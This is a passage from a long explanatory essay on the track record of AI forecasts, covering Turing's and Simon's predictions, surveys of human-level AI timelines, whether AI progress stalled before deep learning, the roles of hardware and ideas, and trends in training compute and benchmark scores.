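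Alan Turing (1950) proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of "making the right identification after five minutes of questioning". He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Nobody can score this second prediction, because he didn't specify whose objections would count.

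The first prediction can be tested by running the game. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 students and paid online workers to play it. GPT-4.5, told to act as a shy young person who uses internet slang, passed for the human in 73% of its games, so interrogators were right 27% of the time. With minimal instructions, it passed in 36%, which still meets Turing's standard, although it fell just short among the students. Turing's date was therefore at most about 25 years too early.

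Turing's hardware estimate was good, since an ordinary personal computer in 2000 had roughly 10⁹ bits of working memory. But nobody then knew how to write the program. Llama 3.1, the other model that did well in the experiment, has 405 billion parameters and needs thousands of times as much storage as he allowed. The game also turned out to be a weak test of intelligence. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. It won 23% of its games, not far below the 30% that Turing's wording required.

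On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk he had written with his fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints. One was that a digital computer would become "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the talk.

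The other three predictions are harder to score. One was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to prove since the 1930s, but a person had thought of the conjecture, so whether this counts depends on what "discover" means. Another was that a computer would write music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value, but Simon didn't say which critics or how many.

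The last prediction, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein give it, was that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Psychologists borrowed many ideas from computing, but most of their theories never took that form. Conversable Economist's version stops after "qualitative statements", which makes the prediction almost trivially true. Anyone who judges old forecasts from quotations risks being misled by a cut like this.

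### Dates for human-level AI

In a review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser read the original texts of many early predictions. The first four rows below draw on that review (Muehlhauser 2016).

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of "doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | A machine that designs better machines and transforms science | 1978 | Missed |
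| I. J. Good, 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" this century, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Missed |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1997 | Missed |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities | About 2010 | Missed |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2002 | A computer that passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |

Simon predicted that machines would be technically capable of all human work by 1980, and they weren't. People usually quote the prediction from a 1965 book that reprinted it. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in some manual work, problem-solving and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in work that machines do better, just as a lawyer who types faster than her assistant still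 gains by leaving him the typing. Simon's claim is still weaker than HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper as well as better.

Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, was unusual in stating his uncertainty. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years, if it came within a hundred years at all. He thought it more likely than not that it would, and that prediction could still come true by 2059. By 1970 his date for an ultraintelligent machine was 1994, give or take ten years. If "more probable than not" in his 1965 forecast meant 60%, that forecast has a squared error of 0.36, somewhat worse than the 0.25 for a coin toss.

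The most extravagant quotation of the period may not be genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it. Darrach's article also called Turing "Ronald" and described the robot Shakey as nearly ready to explore the Moon, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, who estimated that it would take four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no trace of that estimate before 1977, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was.

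Moravec, a roboticist, based his prediction on when growing computing power would match his estimate of the brain's. The 2010 date in the table comes from Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online list of failed predictions, and needs checking against Moravec's book. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has a public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on his predicted date. The bet's rules call for two-hour interviews, so Jones and Bergen's five-minute games don't settle it.

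### Errors in the other direction

Go players and programmers overestimated how long computers would take to beat people at Go. In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed ten years in an interview with *Wired*. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol in March 2016, using deep neural networks that earlier programs had lacked. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had argued in 1963 that forecasters were usually too conservative because they extend past trends, "predicting faster railroad trains" while overlooking aeroplanes.

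The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is the most famous pessimist about AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND, he pointed out how badly computers played chess. Two years later, MIT's Mac Hack program beat him at the game, but he had been describing the programs of 1965. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak but judged its criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the methods of the 1960s. Such statements were often wrong if taken literally, but many were right about programs built from hand-written rules.

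### How optimistic the early researchers were

Muehlhauser found that between 1956 and about 1973 some of AI's founders did predict human-level machines within twenty years, though the common story is that researchers have done so ever since the field began. Shannon, who attended the founding conference at Dartmouth College, thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". In 1961 he had suggested that recognising patterns or translating languages might require a new kind of computer. His description of it, in which groups of components would perform a function together and no single part would have an easily described job, fits a neural network fairly well.

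John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, was also skeptical. In a 1961 discussion, Minsky said an existing IBM computer with more memory might match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Most early AI papers gave no date for human-level AI, and Muehlhauser suggests that doubters may have had less reason to write about the subject.

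The best evidence of what ordinary researchers expected is a 1972 poll reported by Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, according to *Michie Survey* by AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence on AI timelines. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. In *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), Katja Grace, who later led the large survey of AI researchers, put the median at fifty years, which was longer than in almost every survey since.

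The poll offered only about five answers, so someone who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. It also didn't ask how confident people were. When Grace wrote, only about a quarter of the respondents had turned out to be wrong. The fifty-year deadline passed in 2022, but the predictions of about four in ten respondents still can't have been proved wrong.

After 1973 few experts predicted when human-level AI would arrive. Muehlhauser's data contain only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power. Excitement returned in the early 1980s, but mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow commercial tasks. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn their colleagues against promising too much.

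Muehlhauser also tried to work out what he would have believed at the time. He thinks the optimists could have persuaded him if he had studied the question for less than 15 hours, but that 40 hours would probably have brought him closer to Shannon's view. Since he already knew how the predictions had turned out, this is weak evidence that a careful outsider could have recognized the early promises as too optimistic.

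### Ninety-five predictions in a spreadsheet

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature systematically, because individual quotations can't show how forecasters behave in general. They collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed these 95 in *How We're Predicting AI*.

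Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the year that a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. If someone predicted only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, taking the midpoint can place "within about 100 years" fifty years earlier than "in about 100 years", although the two forecasters may mean much the same thing.

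Armstrong and Sotala found that gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. These two sets and the 15 predictions that had already failed all looked almost identical, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used the wrong groups when they compared expert and non-expert predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. It had a column for how each person reached a prediction, and one of the eight possible entries was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts relying on intuition and non-experts relying on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. Five people, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil,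 appeared in both groups. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was counted as a non-expert, and the journalist Darrach as an expert. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post of the same title, and blamed a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the data meant.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. "AGI researchers" here are those who work specifically on general intelligence.

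| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although the data are sparse. This removes the evidence that experts predict no differently from anyone else, but it doesn't show that they predict well. The forecasts still disagree widely after the correction, which is enough to prove that many of them are wrong by decades. They also still cluster somewhat around twenty years, much more strongly among AGI researchers and futurists than among other AI researchers.

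The similarity to failed predictions also still holds, but it is little evidence of how good the forecasters were. AGI had not arrived, so a prediction counted as failed once its deadline passed, however good the reasoning behind it. The comparison therefore only separates predictions with earlier deadlines from those with later ones.

Even if forecasters always said AGI was twenty years away, that wouldn't prove they were irrational. In the dice game described earlier, the expected wait never shortens. If AGI had the same chance of arriving each year, and the median wait was always twenty years, there would be a one in eight chance of sixty years passing without it. But forecasters who are unsure of the yearly chance should lengthen their estimates as years pass without AGI, unless progress gives them a reason not to.

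AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey averages and other unsuitable entries from the dataset, leaving 65 predictions. Predictions made before and after 2000 place human-level AI about equally far in the future. This could mean that forecasters ignored the years that had already passed without it, or that progress offset those years. Most of the predictions were also made less than twenty years apart, so there was little time for a change to show. The six from before 1980 all fall below the median distance of 30 years, which would happen by chance only one time in 64. Early published forecasts were therefore probably more optimistic than later ones.

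The 65 predictions are far from a random sample. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70% come from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

### Why the forecasts went wrong

Armstrong and Sotala put much of the blame on a lack of feedback. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right. Someone predicting AGI may wait a whole career to find out. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on studies of other fields. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) accepts that AI looks like a subject on which experts do badly, but it did not check how badly. It also notes that physicists correctly predicted a new particle, the Higgs boson.

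Forecasts of human-level AI can have vague targets, as the answers to one of Kruel's questions show. Kruel asked AI researchers when machines would be roughly as good as humans at several kinds of work. Pei Wang took this to mean a machine that processes information by the same principles as people, even if its abilities differ. Nils Nilsson preferred to predict when AI could do about 80% of human jobs. A short survey would have recorded only a year from each, without showing that the years referred to different events.

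Optimists are also more likely to join the field and to make predictions about it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that AGI researchers predict human-level AI roughly two decades earlier than other AI researchers do. That gap fits this explanation, though AGI researchers might simply know more. The need for funding may also make predictions more optimistic. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He had no obvious reason to make this up, but it is one researcher's account of his own field.

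The evidence also does not support the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of it. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected AI to take.

Selective memory has better support. A writer who expects AI in ten years can sell an exciting book about it, while one who expects it in 150 may never mention it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of a dataset that recorded Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor as a prediction but left out Kapor's, that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Surveys also reach people with less exciting predictions, and they tend to give dates up to about a decade later than public statements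 from similar people. This bias is too small to explain Simon's error.

Simon's error looks more like what *Fortune* called the "first-step fallacy", the belief that success with a simple system is the first step towards an intelligent machine. His evidence in 1957 included a program that told the letter O from the letter A, one that proved theorems in logic and one that played a fair game of checkers. Programs like these often worked by searching through possibilities, which multiply with each step ahead. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking two moves ahead for each side means considering 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, sequences, and looking four moves ahead means considering more than two trillion. Early researchers also thought that the principles behind good chess would carry over to other kinds of thinking, but Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, could only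 play chess.

Simon published his reasoning at the time, so this explanation doesn't depend only on hindsight. The engineer Danny Hillis later described seeing the same mistake at MIT. When he arrived in 1974, the AI laboratory seemed to be growing explosively, but within a few years it was clear that the methods behind its simple demonstrations didn't work on larger problems.

### What old failures imply for new forecasts

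Every prediction of AGI whose deadline has passed has failed, but that has to be true until AGI arrives, and it leaves out the predictions whose deadlines are still ahead. Only 15 of the 95 predictions Armstrong and Sotala collected had failed by 2012, and the median predicted date was 2030. Kurzweil's forecast can't be counted as a failure before the end of 2029.

The failed predictions count against anyone who was confident of an early date, and against the method behind that confidence. A prominent researcher who concludes from recent results that AGI is ten years away is doing what Simon did. The results are far more impressive now, but inferring a date from them is no better tested. Moravec, like Cotra, compared computers with the brain. If he did expect humanlike machines by 2010, his error suggests that enough computing power may be available long before anyone can turn it into intelligence.

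Forecasters in the 1950s had no long record of measured performance to extrapolate. Chess later provided one, because programs and people play under the same rating system. In 1990 Kurzweil extrapolated the improvement of chess programs and predicted that a computer would beat the best human player by 2000. This happened in 1997, three years before his deadline and thirty years after Simon's. Kurzweil had the advantage of making his prediction much closer to the event, and one success proves little. He also knew what rating a program needed to beat the champion, whereas nobody knows what score on any current test would amount to AGI.

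In 1977 McCarthy said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. Armstrong and Sotala draw a similar distinction between insight and grind (hard work and money). People predict grind fairly well. Video-game companies, for example, often release games late, but rarely by an absurd margin. If AGI now requires only grind, the failures of the 1960s are a poor guide to present forecasts. But in 1957 Simon also thought the main insight had arrived, and told his audience that researchers already had "the elements of a theory" of how people solve ill-defined problems, so a forecaster who says that only grind remains needs better evidence than Simon had.

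## Whether AI progress stalled before deep learning

According to a common account, AI disappointed everyone in the 1970s and then made no real progress until deep learning took off in 2012. If so, a field can stall for forty years and then advance very fast, and today's steady trends are weak evidence that AI won't stall again. But people who say that AI stalled may mean that money and interest collapsed, that programs stopped getting better, or that nobody had ideas that led towards general intelligence. These claims need separate tests, because programs can keep improving after funding disappears, and a good idea can be published decades before computers are fast enough to use it.

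### Money and interest

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published an assessment of AI by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field. Lighthill saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but little in the research meant to connect the two, including work on general-purpose robots. He blamed many of the field's failures on how quickly the number of possibilities grows as problems get larger, which Simon had underestimated. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the report led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities.

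American funders made narrower cuts. In 1966 an advisory committee saw no immediate prospect of machines translating general scientific texts, and the government cancelled its translation projects. DARPA, the military research agency, reduced its AI funding in the early 1970s, after Congress told it to favour work with a clear military purpose. Funding for neural network research almost disappeared after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book criticising the approach in 1969.

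Historians disagree about whether these cuts amounted to a collapse. In his history of AI, Nilsson calls the decade from 1975 "boomtimes" because the promise of applications kept total funding up. Expert systems then attracted far more money. One of them, R1, worked out the parts needed for each order at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and a new British programme restored the funding lost after Lighthill's report.

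The systems built during that boom relied on thousands of rules that engineers had to maintain by hand, and they failed on cases that the rules didn't cover. From 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed as ordinary workstations caught up with them, and many suppliers went out of business. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, wound down in 1992 without producing them. Commercial interest in AI collapsed, but only after a decade of growth, and the earlier cuts fell mainly on Britain and on particular lines of research.

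### Programs that kept improving

Chess programs improved steadily through both AI winters. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec charts their rise from an Elo rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, or roughly 46 points a year. A player rated 50 points above an opponent can expect to score 57% against them, and one rated 500 points above can expect 95%. At that rate, a typical program would have lost almost every game to one written ten years later.

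Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found a similar rate for chess, where progress was fairly smooth from the 1960s until about 2008.

| Problem | Improvement | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year | Four decades |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year | Three decades |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year | Two decades |
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | Performance up 5–15% a year | Competitions from 2007 to 2011 |

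In these areas, better algorithms contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as faster hardware. Grace warns that her estimates are probably optimistic, because people notice and write about the problems on which progress is fast. For example, in her data on logic puzzles, surveys that picked their puzzles afterwards showed much faster progress than the competitions did.

Progress in machine learning looked weaker. Grace found that gains in percentage accuracy had shrunk steeply over recent decades, though some vision tasks had started to improve faster. She cautions that when progress slows on one measure, it always speeds up on another. For example, a program that goes from 98% to 99% accuracy gains one percentage point but halves its errors.

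Speech recognition improved for years before deep learning, then arguably stalled. By IBM's account, its recogniser got 43% of the words in telephone conversations wrong in 1995 and 15.2% in 2004, so errors fell by about 11% a year. Progress then slowed until researchers brought in deep networks around 2011. Someone who joined the field in 2005 could reasonably have called it stuck, even though errors had fallen by almost two-thirds over the previous decade.

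The fastest improvement came in mixed-integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities have to be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to send to each city. Robert Bixby, who co-founded two companies that sell such software, tested twelve releases of one package, CPLEX, on identical computers. He gave each release up to 30,000 seconds on each of 1,892 real problems. Bixby (2012) estimates that the software became more than 29,000 times faster between its 1991 and 2007 releases. A second package, Gurobi, started at about the same level in 2009 and became 16.2 times faster by 2012. Together, the two gains amount to a speedup of about 470,000 times, not counting any gains from faster computers.

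Hernandez and Brown describe the same trend as a doubling of speed every 13 months. Cotra dated it to 1996–2017 in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints. Over those 21 years, speed would double 19.4 times (252/13), a gain of roughly 700,000-fold. But the software Bixby tested dates from 1991 to 2012, and his own factors give the smaller total. By 2015 he put the gain since 1991 at more than 1.1 million-fold, in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015). He also calculated that new software on a 1991 computer would be about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a new computer.

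Bixby ran Gurobi and had a commercial reason to report large gains, as Hernandez and Brown point out. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) separately tested solvers and found that better algorithms made them only about 50 times faster between 2001 and 2020, a doubling about every 40 months. That test misses the biggest jump, which came in 1998, and understates progress on problems that the old solvers couldn't finish. Even so, a forecaster shouldn't expect algorithms in general to improve as fast as Bixby's figures suggest.

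The 1998 jump is more informative than the average rate because it shows that research had continued while commercial methods stagnated. Mathematicians had been publishing relevant theory for thirty years, but Bixby says virtually none of it had reached commercial software, whose basic methods for whole-number problems still dated from the 1970s. His team then put as many of the old ideas as they could into a single release, which ran more than ten times faster than the one before.

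The claim that performance stopped improving is false for every long series here. But these series cover only what people could measure, and factoring and optimisation are hardly AI. Nobody kept a comparable record for common sense or conversation, where the claim is most plausible. Muehlhauser quotes a historian who judged that the intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than it had ten years earlier.

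### Neural networks before AlexNet

The history of neural networks is the best test of whether researchers had run out of useful ideas. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a simple network that learns to sort examples into two classes. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. When it gets an example wrong, a rule adjusts the weights to move the total towards the correct side of the threshold.

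Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a perceptron can never learn some simple tasks. One is to take two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. A perceptron with weights a and b outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is greater than its threshold t. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. It must output 1 when either input alone is 1, so a and b are both greater than t. But then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

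A network with an extra layer between input and output can solve this problem, but it needs a way to adjust the weights in the middle. Backpropagation does this by working backwards through the layers from the error in the output, calculating how much a small change in each weight would change the error. It then adjusts every weight to reduce the error. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying mathematics in 1970, and Paul Werbos suggested using it for neural networks in his 1974 thesis. Few people noticed until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated the method in 1986. Researchers developed the procedure that trains today's language models during years when AI progress had supposedly stalled.

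In 1989, Yann LeCun used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from postcodes. The network's design had roots in Kunihiko Fukushima's work from 1980. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so once it has learned to detect an edge in one corner, it can detect edges everywhere. It also needs far fewer weights than a network that connects every pixel to every unit. By the late 1990s, banks were using later versions of LeCun's system to read cheques.

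Text and speech posed another problem, because a network that reads one word at a time has to carry information across many steps. If the error signal shrinks by 10% at each step, only about 0.003% of it (0.9¹⁰⁰) is left after a hundred steps, so the network can't learn how an early word affects a late one. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a network whose memory cells pass the signal along almost unchanged. Learned gates control what enters and leaves the cells. Google rebuilt its translation service around LSTMs in 2016.

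AlexNet was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, a combination first published 23 years earlier. It added several smaller improvements, such as randomly switching off units during training so that the network didn't rely too heavily on any of them. The larger differences from the earlier work were a training set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, which nobody had assembled before 2009, and two graphics cards that ran for almost a week.

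Researchers clearly developed important ideas between 1969 and 2012, but until someone builds general intelligence, it is harder to say whether those ideas led towards it. People who expect scaled-up neural networks to reach AGI should conclude that researchers developed much of what the field needed during the supposed stall. Critics such as Marcus can answer that this work led to good pattern recognisers, but that the field still lacks the ideas AGI requires.

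### Slow computers

Moravec thought that AI had "marked time" for thirty years because the computers its researchers used barely got faster. In 1960 they used machines costing millions of dollars that ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). In the 1980s they typically used a $100,000 Vax or a $10,000 Sun workstation, both of which ran at about 1 MIPS. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but in AI the improvement went into giving more people cheaper machines. After 1990 prices had little further to fall, and the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

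Moravec saw the effect of faster computers in programs that read text. At 10 MIPS, these programs relied on descriptions of letter shapes written by people, but above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. EQP, the program that proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. On a typical AI machine of the 1980s, the same proof would have taken almost five years.

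The same arithmetic is more extreme for AlexNet, which took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. If each counts as one instruction, a 1-MIPS computer would have needed about 16,000 years, and Moravec's 500-MIPS machine of 1998 would have needed about 32. LeCun had the right kind of network in 1989, but he couldn't have trained one the size of AlexNet.

Moravec's account also explains why chess is a poor guide to the rest of AI. Computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity. He estimates that Deep Blue's special chips matched a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 6,000 times the computing power available to an ordinary AI program a year later. Grace attributes about half of the progress in chess to hardware, a gain that researchers who stayed at 1 MIPS for thirty years did not have.

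### Missing ideas

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, thought AI first needed researchers of Einstein's calibre. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls McCarthy writing that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI. When Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about a trillion operations per second, a million times what AI researchers then had, his colleagues thought him horribly pessimistic.

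In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether Moravec had shown that computing power was what limited AI progress. Hanson noted that many AI researchers had avoided the fields Moravec used as examples of improvement with better computers, such as chess and handwriting recognition, because those fields seemed to depend on raw speed. These researchers had chosen problems they thought depended on how much a program knew. If they were right, faster computers wouldn't have helped them much.

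Hanson also argued that if progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, a government could speed it up by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a small model in which a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, need 100 million MIPS each, and see their computers double in power every year, so they succeed in year 20. Ten researchers with the whole budget would have enough power by year 14, but Moravec doubted that so few people could do the necessary trial and error in time. He thereby conceded much of Hanson's point, because if people also have to make enough attempts, computing power alone doesn't determine when they succeed.

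Andrej Karpathy ran something closer to an experiment in 2022, when he rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network. The original took three days to train, and the copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that the network made 60% fewer errors after he added techniques invented since 1989. He kept the same training data and didn't make the network slower to run, so better ideas would have helped LeCun even on the computers of 1989. But slow computers had probably delayed those ideas too, because most were refinements that researchers found by running many experiments, which is much easier when each takes 90 seconds instead of three days.

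Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the human brain, before 2030. A graphics card that Nvidia sold for $1,600 in 2022 can perform about 83 trillion operations a second, or 83 million MIPS. Nobody can run a human-level AI on one. Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it, so this doesn't refute Moravec's explanation of the stall, but it shows that hardware with roughly the computing power he estimated for the brain isn't enough for human-level AI.

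### How far researchers thought they had come

Starting in 2012, Hanson asked AI researchers he met how much of the way to human-level ability their subfield had come in the previous twenty years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists their answers. Most said 5% or 10%. A specialist in robotic grasping said less than 1%, and Claire Cardie, who works on natural language processing, said 20%. Two respondents said that constraint satisfaction, the task of finding values that obey a set of rules, had already passed human level.

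If a field covers 10% of the distance in twenty years and keeps the same pace, it needs another 180 years. At 5% it needs 380, and at 20% it needs 80. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away.

The survey answers are a useful record of how people in the field saw its progress, which they felt was slow but had not stopped. They are much weaker as a forecast, because only about fifteen people took part, nobody can measure the distance they were estimating, and the extrapolation assumes that the pace never changes. AI Impacts reports in its summary that just one respondent saw progress speeding up, but lists four in its updated table.

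Language provides a partial test. In 2016 Henry Kautz estimated that twenty years of progress in language had covered 10% of the distance to human level, which implies another 180 years at the same pace. Nine years later, GPT-4.5 passed for a person in most of its five-minute conversations with Jones and Bergen's interrogators. That is far from human-level command of language, but it is hard to reconcile with the pace Kautz described. He also said that progress was accelerating, which the 180-year extrapolation ignores.

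### What the cause of a delay means for forecasts

A method that needs both an idea and enough computing power can't work until the later of the two arrives:

arrival = max(date of the idea, date of affordable compute).

The main idea behind convolutional networks came before computers were fast enough to use it well, so growth in computing power could help predict when they would succeed. Suppose someone in 1990 had known how much computation AlexNet would need and assumed researchers would wait a week for a result. AlexNet would then require a computer running at about 830,000 MIPS. A researcher who started with 1 MIPS in 1990 and doubled it every year, as Moravec's figures suggest, would reach that speed after 19.7 years, or around 2010, two years before AlexNet appeared.

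Nobody in 1990 knew that figure, or that the network would also need a million labelled photographs. A forecaster could have predicted the growth in computing power but not how much would be needed. Cotra faced the same problem when forecasting AGI thirty years later.

If the missing idea for AGI comes after the necessary computing power, growth in computing power gives only the earliest possible date. A forecaster who doesn't know which will come last has to allow for both possibilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that enough compute for AGI will be affordable by 2035, and a 40% chance that researchers will find the missing idea by then. If the two are independent, the chance of having both is 36%. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because faster computers also help researchers find ideas.

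Progress in a field limited by ideas can change abruptly, as it did in linear programming, the simpler relative of the whole-number problems Bixby tested. In the mid-1980s practitioners thought linear programming software had gone about as far as it could. But Narendra Karmarkar had published a new method in 1984, and rivals improved the old one to keep up. Between 1988 and 2004 better algorithms made the software about 3,300 times faster, twice the gain from better machines. After 2004 progress almost stopped, by Bixby's account. Extrapolating the trend would have produced a forecast that was too low in 1985 and too high in 2004.

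Deep learning's rapid rise may owe something to a similar backlog. Researchers after 2012 could draw on decades of ideas that earlier computers had been too slow to test properly, much as Bixby's team drew on thirty years of unused theory in 1998. AI developers now have far more computing power than Moravec's colleagues had, so fewer good ideas are likely to be waiting for faster machines. If the backlog accounts for much of the progress since 2012, a forecaster who expects progress to continue at the same rate is assuming that researchers will produce new ideas as fast as they used up the old ones.

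## What new methods have done to measured trends

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expects a new method to take over where language models stop and to improve at the same rate. If he is right, a forecaster can extend today's curves without knowing which method will produce AGI. He counts two bends in AI's measured trends, around 2010 and 2024. Both came with new training methods, so they offer a partial test of his claim.

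### Training compute after 2010

Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, and roughly every six months after that. Yearly growth therefore rose from about 1.5-fold to fourfold. Globaia, which turns Epoch AI's data into public charts, also gives about fourfold a year since 2010.

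Someone who extended the old trend from 2010 would have expected training runs to grow 64-fold by 2020. At the new rate, they grew about a million-fold. The old rate would have taken until 2043 to produce that much growth.

Most of the extra growth came from people buying more chips, because spending more on neural networks had become worthwhile. The new method changed the trend in spending, but chips didn't start improving faster, and the price of computation kept to its earlier trend. Forecasters should therefore expect a new method to disturb trends that depend on buyers' choices more than those that depend on what factories can make.

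The new trend was also hard to measure in its first years. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is 11.5-fold growth a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about fivefold a year since 2020. Over five years, the faster rate multiplies compute by about 200,000 and the slower one by about 3,000. Forecasts would have been far too low if they extended the pre-2010 trend and far too high if they extended the first few years of the new one.

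### Benchmark scores after 2024

OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. To see how they affected the pace of progress, an analyst needs a measure that covers models from before and after their release. Single tests don't stay useful long enough, because new models soon score close to 100% on them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method, which treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

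score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

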